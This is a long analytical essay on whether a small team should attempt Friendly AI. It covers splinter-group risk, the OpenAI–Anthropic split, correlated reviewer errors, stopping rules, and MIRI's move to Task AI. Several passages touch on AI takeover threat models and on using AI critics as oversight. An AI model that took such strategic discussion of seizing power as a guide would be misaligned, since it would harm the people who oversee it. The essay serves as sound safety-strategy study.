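If five people each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With twenty people it is about 88%. This is true even if none of them is selfish or biased.

The chance that someone acts wrongly also depends on the size of the harm. In the paper's main example, the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, one person alone would wrongly act about 16% of the time, and a group of five would include at least one such person about 58% of the time. If the true value is −2, the chance for a group of five falls to 11%. A splinter group is therefore most likely to form around a design that is bad but looks nearly good enough, which is what a serious attempt at Friendly AI would probably produce. Muehlhauser and Dai both thought a near miss might be worse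 than an indifferent AI. If so, the designs people are most tempted to build may include some of the most harmful ones.

One of the paper's historical cases is Rotblat, the physicist who later left Los Alamos. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction, and he vowed to tell nobody. Other scientists could have noticed the same thing, and some may have kept quiet for the same reason. When war broke out, Rotblat decided that the risk of a German bomb outweighed the danger of speaking. He confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong, but he could not take the information back when he changed his mind in 1944.

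The formula assumes that one person is enough to build an AI, which is doubtful. If a splinter group needs at least three of the five team members, the chance that one forms falls from 41% to 0.9%. But outsiders who know the theory can join too. Among twenty people who know it, the chance that at least three wrongly want to build is 32%, and among fifty it is 89%. So keeping the team small does little to reduce the risk if the team teaches the theory to everyone else.

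The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because team members read the same papers and persuade one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that all five make the same mistake, such as accepting a false assumption. Otherwise each member has a 5.3% chance of going wrong independently, so each person's total chance of error is still 10%.

| How the five people's errors arise | At least one wrongly wants to build | At least three do |
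|---|---|---|
| All separately | 41% | 0.9% |
| About half from a shared mistake | 28% | 5% |
| All from a shared mistake | 10% | 10% |

A team whose members think alike is less likely to split, but its members are worse at catching one another's mistakes and more likely to be wrong together. If most of them are wrong, there is no correct verdict for a splinter group to reject. Recruiting people who think independently improves the team's verdicts but also brings in more people who might ignore them.

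A dissenter who understood the curse would allow for it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the adjustment for a case in which people's errors are as spread out as the true values of the actions they consider. A person deciding alone should act if they estimate the action's value to be above zero, but one of two people able to act should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54, and one of four only if it is above 1. This works if dissenters regard their colleagues' judgment as roughly equal to their own. A member who dismisses the others' judgment, as Yudkowsky dismissed the record of past philosophers, will see no reason to adjust.

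Dissenters are sometimes right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. But Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the mavericks who did good better than the ones who did harm. Leaking a document is also a poor model for building a superhuman AI. If the team is wrong to stop, somebody can usually reopen the question later, but not after a splinter group has built the wrong machine.

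### What happened when AI companies split

AI companies have split several times, which gives a partial test of Dai's fear. Dario Amodei, who had argued with Yudkowsky about strategy in 2013, was vice-president of research at OpenAI in December 2020. That month he and six colleagues announced that they were leaving, and they went on to found Anthropic.

The founders described the new company as a research programme. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes a 2021 launch statement in which Anthropic aimed for advances that would let it build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems". In an interview the next year, Amodei said the group had been trying to make a focused bet at OpenAI on "scaling plus safety", where scaling means training larger models with more data and computing power.

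Later accounts also describe a good deal of personal conflict. According to a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by To Vima, the founders left over safety concerns, but also after years of competing for power and credit. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Greg Brockman, the company's president. Amodei also wrote a long memo contrasting "market" companies, which sell products, with "public good" companies, which study the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

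Kevin Roose of *The Atlantic* interviewed more than 150 people for his own account. According to 龙's summary in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, Amodei left because he believed he could not trust OpenAI's leaders, above all Altman. The distrust went back to 2017, when Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, discussed raising money by auctioning rights to future AGI to several governments. Amodei warned them by email that this would intensify an arms race. OpenAI told Roose that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. Amodei has played down the quarrel. Business Today (2026) quoted him in June as being at peace with Anthropic "doing things our way" while OpenAI did things its own way.

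The practical details are closest to what Dai had in mind. According to 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), another summary of Roose's article, the seven used a secret chat group to work out which researchers to take, where to find money and how many processors they would need. The two sides discussed how many employees could go, how long each would refrain from hiring the other's staff, and whether any internal research could leave with them. After the announcement, OpenAI cut off their email and remotely locked their laptops, but it could not take away what they knew. Amodei had led the work on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and his team had found the scaling laws, which predict how a model improves as it grows.

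Amodei had also been unusually careful with research at OpenAI. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a report in The Information, describes him pushing for reviews of "information hazards" and making many of his team's code repositories and chat channels private while the company encouraged staff to share their work openly. Trustworthy people of the kind the Singularity Institute wanted may be less likely to leak dangerous knowledge but more likely to leave, taking that knowledge with them, when they think their colleagues are being careless.

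The main difference between this split and Dai's scenario is that OpenAI had not decided to stop, so the case is no evidence about how often people defy a decision to give up. Dai feared that people would leave because their team had become too cautious for them, while Anthropic's founders said that theirs wasn't cautious enough. The case does support the part of his argument about knowledge, since a small group left with what it knew and built a rival of similar strength. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at a price that valued the company at about $1.27 trillion, according to 钛媒体's *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手*.

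The effect on safety is harder to judge. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that generative AI might not have boomed so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. Amodei defends what he calls a race to the top, in which a leading company that behaves well pressures others to do the same. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months. A company can only hold back a model it has built, so this is a real benefit of having a cautious developer at the front. Whether it outweighs several years of faster competition depends on what OpenAI would have done without a rival, which nobody can observe.

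Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said they would release no product before a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure would not distract them. They also planned to advance the technology as fast as they could while keeping safety ahead. Like earlier founders who were worried about AI safety, Sutskever responded by starting another company to build the technology that worried him.

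In November 2023, six months before he left, Sutskever and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. Within days almost the entire staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman returned. The threat of a split can be enough to reverse a board's decision. These directors had tried only to replace one executive, and a board that tried to end the research altogether could expect at least as much trouble.

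These cases are famous, so they probably make splits look more common than they are. Many researchers who leave AI companies use their knowledge for something harmless. Someone defecting from a Friendly AI team in 2012 would also have had far less to gain, because investors were not yet spending billions of dollars on people who could train large models.

### Research that is hard to stop

People can spread a line of research without leaving or breaking any agreement. In a 2012 exchange with Muehlhauser, Dai said he had noticed two difficulties with doing supposedly safe parts of Friendly AI research in public. It was hard to tell beforehand whether a problem was safe, and hard to slow the work down once it had momentum.

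He also thought that the safe and unsafe problems were connected. Someone who wants to specify coherent extrapolated volition has to ask what a preference is, which leads to decision theory. Decision theory leads to logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that one has not yet proved or disproved. Every reasoner with limited time faces that problem, so a good solution could help an Unfriendly AI as much as a Friendly one. A curious researcher would naturally move from each question to the next, and there is no obvious place to stop.

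Dai doubted that careful hiring would solve this. Even if the first researchers are very conscientious, other people will read their papers and take up the subject, and some of them will publish dangerous results by accident or to build an academic reputation. Suppose a team of five publishes its work, and every researcher in the field draws in one more each year. After five years there are 160 researchers, only 3% of whom were carefully hired. If one in ten ignores a call to stop, 16 people will continue the work.

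Muehlhauser replied that he and Yudkowsky agreed with these points, and that Yudkowsky seemed set on a small, closed, "basement-style" team. Dai found this confusing because the Institute had already started supporting research associates who could publish openly, and had released a list of open problems. He asked why, if its leaders knew about the slippery slope, nobody had brought it up when they discussed whether to publish papers on updateless decision theory, which Dai himself had proposed. He admitted that he had put the worry into general terms only the day before.

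His own difficulty in giving up decision theory matters because he was a critic with no post to protect. The cause looks more like the curiosity Rotblat saw at Los Alamos than sunk costs or concern for status, and people who work on hard theoretical problems for pleasure tend to have a lot of that curiosity.

By 2013 MIRI was running workshops to interest mathematicians in its problems. Muehlhauser thought it very useful to gather exceptionally able young people and turn their attention to Friendly AI theory, strategy and altruism. When he asked new donors and workshop participants how they had found MIRI, the most common answer was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky was publishing free online. Dai supported drawing people into strategy and altruism but objected to starting them on the theory. He thought some would find a problem so interesting that they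 kept working on it after learning that it helped AGI in general. Others would discover that their Friendliness problem required solving a capability problem first, and switch to that.

Decision theory does not appear to have done the damage Dai feared, since today's large neural networks draw very little on MIRI's mathematics. He seems to have been wrong about which research was risky, which fits his claim that people cannot reliably tell beforehand.

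Research on learning from human preferences is a better example of what he meant. In 2017 Christiano, Legg, Amodei and three colleagues published a method in which people compare pairs of short clips of an AI's behaviour and say which is better. The AI learns to predict their choices, then learns to behave in ways they would prefer. The method let people convey goals they couldn't write down, which had been a central difficulty in the Friendly AI plan. Amodei's group at OpenAI later used it to steer language models away from harmful output. It also turned programs that only continued a piece of text into assistants that followed instructions, which made them much more useful and profitable. Its inventors could not have released the safety improvement without the gain in capability. Other developers might well have found the method a few years later, so it is uncertain how much the research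 sped up AI development.

### Solving the problems that leaders can see

A team can also do harm by publishing correct results that nobody could use to build a more powerful AI. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to release an AI until somebody solves it. For instance, most AI companies would hesitate to release a model that gave anyone instructions for a biological weapon. These leaders overlook or fail to understand illegible problems, so they may release an AI before anyone solves them.

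Dai argues that work on legible problems, the ones leaders can see, has little value for preventing a catastrophe and may do harm. Suppose leaders will release a superhuman AI as soon as the legible problems are solved. If those take six years to solve and the illegible ones take ten, the release comes four years too early. If more researchers join the work on legible problems and finish it in four years, the release comes six years too early. But if somebody gets the leaders to understand the illegible problems, the leaders wait the full ten years. Dai therefore thinks that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

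This adds a danger to the study of Friendly AI, even if nobody leaks the research or defects. A team that learned how to keep an AI's goal fixed, but not how to choose a good one, might remove the only objection an impatient builder had understood. Dai criticized MIRI's recent campaign to warn the public on similar grounds. The campaign concentrated on AIs that seize power because their goals are wrong, so if somebody announced a breakthrough on that problem, the public would see no further reason to wait.

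He had wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety for years, and he noticed the argument when he tried to work out why he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic. The argument also explains why momentum is dangerous. A problem may be worth working on while leaders are unaware of it, but no longer be worth working on once they treat solving it as a condition of release. By then the problem has its own specialists and funding, and the specialists will naturally want to continue.

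Several readers doubted that leaders wait for safety problems to be fixed. One recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". If companies will release an AI whatever its visible faults, fixing those faults makes it safer without bringing the release forward. Dai answered that his argument could apply to whichever safety problems do delay a release. The four-month delay to Mythos suggests that such problems exist. His answer keeps the argument valid but narrows its conclusion a great deal, because someone now has to find out which problems they are. Another commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down over a poor specification of how its model should behave, which was what Carlsmith would be working on. If so, his absence would make the specification worse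 without delaying dangerous AI.

Dai had anticipated an objection based on Christiano's defence of his work on human preferences. People may have to solve a visible problem, such as making today's models follow instructions, to gain the knowledge they need for a less visible one, such as supervising an AI that is better than they are at judging its own work. Dai responded by asking whether there were still more obscure problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. This doesn't really answer the objection, because people who go straight to the obscure problems may make no progress if those problems also depend on experience with working models.

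A related objection is that researchers may do better to work on a danger once it becomes visible, because they can then reproduce it in a real model and test their solutions. An additional researcher may add less at that point, since more people are already working on the problem, but someone who works on a problem that nobody can test may spend a whole career on it without result.

One reader distrusted any argument of the form "if we improve this, people will respond badly, so we shouldn't improve it". Dai replied that people who work on AI capabilities could use the same principle, since everybody wants AI to be both capable and safe eventually, and other people's bad decisions make greater capability dangerous. His point about consistency is fair, but a safety result leads to a premature release much less directly than building a dangerous AI leads to having one.

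Another participant complained that such worries had scared researchers away from trying new ideas, and had slowed progress on obscure problems more than they had slowed capability research. A critic thought advancing capabilities had done more harm, but admitted that the question would be hard to study without bias, and nobody in the discussion had figures for either harm.

Much of the disagreement may be about which problems leaders will notice on their own. One commenter suggested that researchers who work on current models expect executives to see many of today's neglected problems as AI becomes more capable, and want to have solutions ready when that happens. Dai is more pessimistic, particularly about philosophical problems. He thinks a company could release a superhuman AI without realising that anybody needed to settle what its values should be.

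### The case for working in the open

In 2012 Nesov argued against working in private from the start, even though privacy might reduce the risk that early research recruits the wrong people, helps rivals or reassures leaders too soon. He thought a private project would probably never begin. He expected open work to produce the theory faster, because more people could contribute, and to show when the remaining task was clear enough for a closed team. It would also provide enough background theory to convince the people that team would need, whom he called "young Conways" after the brilliant mathematician John Conway. He thought they would have little reason to devote their careers to a question with no literature.

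Nesov had a good argument that papers would attract recruits. Muehlhauser wanted mathematicians of about Conway's ability, and few people that able take up a problem they have never heard of. But this attraction worried Dai, because the same papers would reach young mathematicians of similar talent who didn't share the team's concern for safety, and the team could not control which of them became interested.

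Open work would also help a team find its own mistakes. In the earlier example, an overconfident team had a 40% chance of finding a fatal flaw in its design. If outsiders with different blind spots had the same chance, the two groups together would find the flaw 64% of the time. Dai himself appealed to this benefit when he complained that MIRI kept its strategic reasoning in a few people's heads, where nobody could check it. He wanted openness about strategy and caution about technical results, but outsiders would need to see a design to give the most useful criticism of it.

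Nesov wanted a closed project to take over eventually. Dai replied that the founders would have to stop encouraging open work well before then, because people keep working in a field after its founders lose interest. That would be awkward, because open work would be helping the founders most at that point, while the theory was still incomplete and they still needed recruits.

Work that people have already published also stays public if a team later goes private. In the late 1970s, writers at *The Progressive* magazine described how a hydrogen bomb works without ever having had access to the secret. Bostrom and colleagues report that the writers worked out the mechanism themselves, although only four governments are thought to have known it and all had kept it secret. A closed Friendly AI team that grew out of an open field would leave behind far more published work for others to use, along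 with a community of people who had spent years learning how it fits together.

Keeping quiet also affects trust. In early 2016, Brockman argued about openness with Amodei and Karnofsky. Brockman said that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers had to tell all 300 million Americans. Amodei and Karnofsky thought it might be unwise to broadcast the most dramatic forecasts, and Amodei preferred to tell the government first. Brockman concluded that they did not want the public to know what was happening, and years later he saw the conversation as showing a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. Restricting what a team's members may say might stop some knowledge from spreading, but it might also give some of them a reason to leave.

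## Safeguards for the study and what they cost

Nobody knew how to measure a team's sanity, so most people who answered Dai suggested ways to organise a team rather than choose its members. They hoped a well-organised team would make sensible decisions even if some members were overconfident or too attached to the work. Each suggestion helps with some of the dangers Dai named, and nearly all the suggestions need extra people, money or time.

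### Assessors who do not build

One proposal was to have one group judge whether a design is feasible and safe, and a different group build it if the first group approves. The assessors know from the start that they will never build anything, so they don't lose a future role by finding the design unsafe. Sunk costs also influence them less, because years of theory feel less wasted to someone whose job was only to reach a verdict.

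Dai agreed that a separate team might add some sanity, but the only benefit he saw was that its members would not be attached to being Friendly AI researchers. He thought there were probably better uses for the extra resources. The reader who had raised the idea replied that the total resources were not fixed, because donors who shared Karnofsky's fear of Friendly AI might fund an independent feasibility team but would not fund a better team of builders.

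That is a good answer to the money problem, but sceptical donors can't supply qualified people, who were already very scarce. Assessors have to understand the design about as well as its builders do, so each good assessor leaves one fewer person to build it.

Separation also does little to reduce overconfidence, because assessors who learned the theory from the same papers will tend to miss the same flaws. It increases the number of people who could leave with dangerous knowledge. Much of the evidence about safety may appear only during construction, after the assessors have handed over the design.

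The assessors could stay on while the builders work. One of Dai's readers pointed to a team that wrote software for NASA, where the testers and engineers were partly hostile to each other. Testers can earn respect by finding faults, so at least some people on the project have a reason to look for problems. But NASA's testers can check a program against a written specification and run it in a simulator, while Friendly AI assessors might have no agreed account of what the AI should do and no safe way to run it.

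### Two teams on one design

Another reader suggested splitting the researchers into two groups, one trying to prove a design feasible and the other trying to disprove it, perhaps swapping roles partway through. Like the NASA testers, the second group gains by finding a fatal flaw. Swapping roles keeps people from becoming too fond of one side. But somebody still has to judge the argument, and that person needs the same rare knowledge and may have the same biases.

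The two groups could instead work separately on the same task and compare results. If they reach the same conclusion for the same reasons, that is weak evidence that both are reasoning well. Publishers use a similar method to estimate how many errors remain in a book. Suppose one proofreader finds 20 errors, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first found 10 of the 15 errors the second found, or two-thirds. If the first found about two-thirds of all the errors, the book had about 30. Together they found 25, so about 5 remain.

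Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, derived the general formula. Let M be the unknown number of errors, and let p and q be the chances that the first and second reader notice any given one. The first list will contain about Mp errors and the second about Mq, with about Mpq on both. Multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the overlap gives Mp × Mq / Mpq, which is M. If the lists have a and b errors and share c, then Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, gives the number that both readers missed as:

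(a − c)(b − c) / c

The estimate would help a Friendly AI project by giving the team evidence about flaws nobody has found. Although a publisher can sell a book with five misprints, the team would have a strong reason to stop if it estimated that even one fatal flaw remained undiscovered.

The formula works best for long lists of ordinary errors. If the two lists have nothing in common, c is zero and the formula gives no estimate, as Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* notes. Klazar's *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) proves a theorem about how close Polya's estimate comes to the true total. For readers as good as the two in the example, the theorem guarantees a 95% chance of being within 10% of that total only if the text has about 86,000 errors. The estimate is usually much closer than the theorem guarantees, but two teams might find only three or four serious flaws in a design,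 and their estimate would then be little more than a guess.

The formula also treats all errors as equally easy to find. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Algorithm* warns that if some are harder to find, the estimate will be too low. Suppose the book in the example has 10 more errors that neither reader would ever notice. The lists stay the same and the estimate is still 5, but 15 errors remain. Dai worried most about flaws like these, in philosophical assumptions that look right to everyone.

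Polya called it "an essential assumption" that the two proofreaders' chances of noticing an error are independent. If two teams with the same training produce identical lists of 20 flaws, the formula gives zero as the number they missed. They may have found everything, or they may share blind spots. The reader who brought up proofreading thought identical lists would be strong evidence that no errors were left, which is true only if the teams are independent.

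### Programs that fail together

Software engineers have tested whether people who work separately make mistakes independently. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and they fail independently, at least two fail on about three inputs in a million.

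*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports a 1984 test of this assumption by Knight and Leveson. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million more random inputs and compared its answers with those of a program they trusted.

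Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such inputs if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not in a computer's rounded arithmetic. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, and so did the most experienced programmer in the group. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people go wrong in the same places. Overconfidence does not seem to be the explanation, because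 most of the programs were more reliable than their programmers had estimated.

Knight and Leveson did not conclude that extra versions are useless, and in 1997 the software researcher Les Hatton argued that several ordinary versions are a better buy than one excellent version. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini calculated the benefit from Knight and Leveson's data in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000). A single program failed on an average of 698 inputs per million, while three programs voting together failed on 37, about 19 times fewer. If the programs had failed independently, three voting together would have failed on only about 1 input per million.

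Hatton also thought that the advantage of several versions would grow as programmers got better. Littlewood and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a different experiment with 20 programs. Voting only halved the number of failures under the conditions in which single programs were most reliable. They concluded that nobody can assume in advance that several versions are more cost-effective. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) describes a 2001 article in which Lui Sha compared the options for a project with limited time and money, and almost always preferred to put everything into one reliable version.

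AI has now made extra versions cheap to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of AI agent, model and programming language. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests.

| Authors of the programs | Versions | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed | Average failures, one version | Average failures, three voting |
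|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1984 | 27 | 127 | 1,255 | 698 | 37 |
| AI agents, 2026 | 48 | 115 | 429 | 387 | 131 |

(All failures are out of a million inputs.)

When asked about the smallest circle that contains three points, many of the agents used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The same mistake appeared in every programming language and in models from competing companies. Voting helped mainly by overruling the worst programs. It did less to increase the share that never failed, which was 56% for single programs and 68% for groups of three.

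Shulman suggested that confined AIs or emulated brains could work on small pieces of the Friendly AI problem and criticise one another's results. AI agents could now provide some of that criticism, which would ease the shortage of qualified people. But using ten AI critics doesn't give a project ten independent opinions, and the project needs some reason to trust the critics.

Shared mistakes matter more for a Friendly AI than for a missile program. In the earlier example, a team that would catch only 40% of fatal flaws finds none, which raises the chance that the design is safe from 20% to 29%, still too low to justify building. If a second, independent team also finds none, the chance rises to 41%, which is high enough to build. But if the second team has the same blind spots as the first, the chance is still 29%. A project that treats the teams as independent will then build when it should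 give up, so the second review can cause a disaster.

Testing is unlikely to show whether two teams are independent enough. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence even for ordinary software that must be extremely reliable. Friendly AI teams would have much less evidence, because they would produce a few verdicts rather than a million test results.

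### Letting rivals attack the design

Dai preferred the way cryptographers choose their public standards. Dozens of teams submit designs and attack one another's, and other researchers join in. In 1997, for example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology invited proposals for a new standard cipher. It accepted and published 15, and cryptographers spent about two years trying to break them. The institute cut the list to five and in 2000 chose a design by two Belgians, now used worldwide.

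A competition like this deals with overconfidence better than the other safeguards do. It works even when designers don't doubt their own work, because their rivals are eager to find flaws, and a cryptographer can make a career by breaking a famous design. The attackers also come from many countries and traditions, so they are less likely to share a blind spot than two halves of one team.

Even so, they can take years to find a serious flaw. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, an encryption scheme that had reached the fourth round of a later competition. Their attack took about an hour on a single processor core. By then, experts had been studying the scheme in public for almost five years.

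A secret project can hold a contest among its own staff, but it can't bring in the outsiders who make public contests work. Cryptographers can safely publish a cipher because its security depends only on keeping the keys secret. A Friendly AI's design may be dangerous to publish, since a careless reader could remove the parts that slow it down and build the rest. The project could publish its theory of goals and keep the rest secret, but Muehlhauser expected most of the work to be on AI architectures.

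Cryptographers also have a clear test, since anyone who claims to have broken a cipher can prove it by reading a secret message. A critic of a Friendly AI design usually can't prove that the AI's goals would lead to a terrible future without building the AI, so their dispute with the designers might remain unresolved.

Dai himself doubted that an organisation building a Friendly AI would ever have enough people and money for such a competition. Judging by its hiring plan, the Institute was far from having them. In the discussion of *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, Dai observed that the plan seemed to call for one philosopher like Yudkowsky and a group of mathematicians, and asked who would catch the philosopher's mistakes. He thought the Institute shouldn't build the team if it couldn't find a second person with the same skill.

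The large AI companies have plenty of people and money, but they have become less open. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could publish around 2022, as they turned their research into products. Their motive was partly commercial, but any such restriction takes away outside critics' chance to check the work.

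### A rule for stopping

None of these checks helps if a team carries on after bad news. Shulman, whom Dai quoted in *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*, answered that a small team exists largely so that it can abandon any design that "cannot be shown to be safe". Such a team would stop unless it had positive evidence of safety, even if it had searched for fatal flaws and found none.

The phrase "halt, melt, and catch fire" comes from *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, where Yudkowsky used it to describe his decision in 2002 to give up his plans for an AI. He made that decision alone, before he had a working program, and it took him years. A team would have to decide together, perhaps when its machine was nearly finished and a rival was close behind.

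Shulman was describing what he would expect of a very well-chosen team, not proposing a procedure. To make the rule binding, the team would have to write down what counts as evidence of safety before the work starts, because people who have spent ten years on a design will be tempted to lower the standard. Someone outside the team should decide whether to stop, and should control something the builders need, such as money or computers. It would help if that support ended on a fixed date unless the outsiders renewed it, so that the work would stop by default. The researchers would also need some assurance of pay and respectable work after a decision to stop.

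Large clinical trials use a similar arrangement. An independent committee reviews the results as they come in and recommends stopping if they cross limits that the investigators set beforehand. But a Friendly AI project has nothing as clear as deaths and recoveries to count before it switches the machine on.

The invented figures used earlier show how reliable the stopping rule has to be. If a design has a 20% chance of being workable, a perfect and free study is worth 20 points, as long as the team always abandons the design when it proves unworkable. If there is a probability k that the team builds an unworkable design anyway, which loses 50 points, the study is worth 20 − 0.8 × 50 × k, or 20 − 40k. It then does more good than harm as long as the team breaks the rule less than half the time. The people who most want a stopping rule are those who think a workable design is unlikely, and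 they need the rule to be more reliable. At a 2% chance, the study is worth 2 − 49k, so it does more harm than good if the team breaks the rule more than about 4% of the time.

A reliable rule would limit the damage from sunk costs and attachment to a role, but it can't help a team that sincerely believes its evidence is good enough. It also can't restrain members who leave, unless the project can keep them from getting money and computers elsewhere.

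If Dai was right about philosophy, no team could meet Shulman's standard, and everyone could predict before the study began that a team following the rule would stop. The study couldn't lead to a Friendly AI, but it could still spread dangerous knowledge. A team could avoid having to stop by accepting weaker evidence for the philosophical parts of the design, but Dai thought confident people were most likely to be wrong about those parts.

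### Careful builders against careless ones

Muehlhauser called several of these proposals reasonable and expected more to turn up. Since MIRI was still years from recruiting a team, he asked Dai in 2013 whether the question mattered for what MIRI should do now. Dai thought it did, "because it implies that building FAI is even harder than it looked before". He argued that every proposal so far would at least double the resources a project needed, that some would multiply them several times, and that each would slow careful builders down compared with people who didn't care about Friendliness. Given this and his other reasons for pessimism, Dai concluded that working on Friendly AI did little good compared with the harm of bringing AGI closer.

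Another participant had already explained how careful builders could lose even if money for AI kept growing. A project with few safeguards costs less, so somebody can afford it sooner, and it then takes less time to finish. If the largest available budget grows by 20% a year, a project that costs twice as much has to wait about four years longer for funding, and one that costs three times as much waits about six.

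He imagined that researchers prove a theory of Friendly AI in 2050 and everyone accepts it by 2070. In 2090 several governments can afford to build an AGI without using the theory, but none can afford a Friendly one until 2120. He thought at least one of them would very likely refuse to wait 30 years, because the first to succeed might control the world.

His opponent expected caution to become universal if it was correct and AGI was still decades away. Well-funded teams would then all use many safeguards, and only cranks without money would not. Anyone clever enough to build an AGI would also see that a careless attempt would kill them along with everyone else. He replied that proving one design safe doesn't prove that every other design is deadly. A government could accept the theory and still hope that its own cheaper design would turn out well. This seems right, since people often take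 risks that experts warn against when the prize is large and the danger is uncertain.

Dai thinks careful builders can't avoid the delay by doing all their safety work early, because each more powerful kind of AI needs new safeguards that depend on how it works. Even a short delay could put careful builders at a disadvantage, because careless rivals can copy their own AIs and take over more of the economy in the meantime.

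Some safeguards require fewer resources than Dai suggested. One reader thought a feasibility study might need only the two opposed groups, which a project can create by dividing its existing staff. This adds no salaries, but each group has half as many people and will probably take longer. A stopping rule places little burden on the team until it has to stop work. AI agents also make extra reviewers much cheaper than they were in 2013, but they speed up careless builders too, so they may not change who finishes first.

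Dai's argument is strongest against a small project that hopes to build the first superhuman AI. The need for safeguards lowers the chance that a careful team will finish a safe design in time, though it isn't evidence that no such design exists. The lower chance of finishing also makes it less valuable to find out whether the design would work. The size of both effects depends on how close the team's rivals are and whether anyone can slow them down.

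Muehlhauser accepted much of this. He had always assumed that building Friendly AI would take enormous resources, including tight security and far closer scrutiny of philosophical arguments than philosophy departments provide. He did not think MIRI's value lay in building a Friendly AI itself.

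## Whether the builders stopped

MIRI never built a Friendly AI. By 2016 it had turned to a more limited kind of AI. In 2020 it admitted that its main research had largely failed, and in 2023 it decided to campaign for an international halt. The people Dai had worried about eventually had to choose between carrying on and giving up, so MIRI's history is the closest thing to a test of his fears.

### From an all-governing AI to a Task AI

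Bostrom called the kind of AI in the original plan a "sovereign", meaning one that would act on its own to pursue long-term goals for the whole world. A Task AI follows its users' orders. Each order must be limited enough that the AI can complete it with bounded effort and resources, according to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a reference page on AI alignment (the later name for the Friendly AI problem). In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) gave the example of an AI that can "paint all cars pink" without going on to fill everything within its reach with pink cars. A Task AI can also ask its users what they mean before and during the job, as long as it notices that an order is ambiguous.

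Yudkowsky wrote in March 2016 that MIRI and related organisations had "recently become more interested" in sponsoring work on Task AI. One participant in the later dispute also remembered a deliberate switch around 2016, but was not sure of the year.

MIRI (2017) told donors that people would eventually have to decide what the best long-run future is, but that anyone who rushed the decision would probably make catastrophic mistakes. People would first need a long stable period, which would require somebody to end the danger from careless AGI projects. MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was for a careful project to build an AGI with the bare minimum of ability and use it to automate a small set of science and engineering tasks.

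This partly answers Dai's argument from the history of philosophy, because the builders would fix far fewer philosophical answers in advance. Dai later said that he would put less weight on metaethics when arguing against a Task AI, though the design would still depend on decision theory. His main objection was that he knew of no good task. People at MIRI had discussed melting all the GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI models. Dai thought everyone would start building new ones the next day.

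Nobody outside MIRI could tell whether such arguments had caused the change. A reader of *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, a note by MIRI's Rob Bensinger on the 2017 appeal, complained, as Dai had, that MIRI had replaced a one-step plan with a plan of two or three steps and never explained why. Dropping a design is evidence that a team would obey a stopping rule only if the team dropped it because it found the design unsafe, rather than because a new idea looked more promising.

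MIRI had at least thought about who should be able to stop a project. The appeal called for "trustworthy command", which Bensinger said meant, among other things, that non-technical leaders would not object if the technical leaders had to delete the code or abort the project. This condition would keep impatient managers from overruling a cautious technical leader, but it would not restrain an overconfident one, the case Dai feared most. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all its conditions.

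### The closed research and its failure

In 2017 MIRI also began a new line of research. Most AI developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors and produces capable systems that nobody fully understands. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) describes a search for a different foundation that developers could understand and direct from the start. The staff wrote software to test their ideas. They hoped to learn what it takes to align an AI with limited tasks, and left the full problem of coherent extrapolated volition for later.

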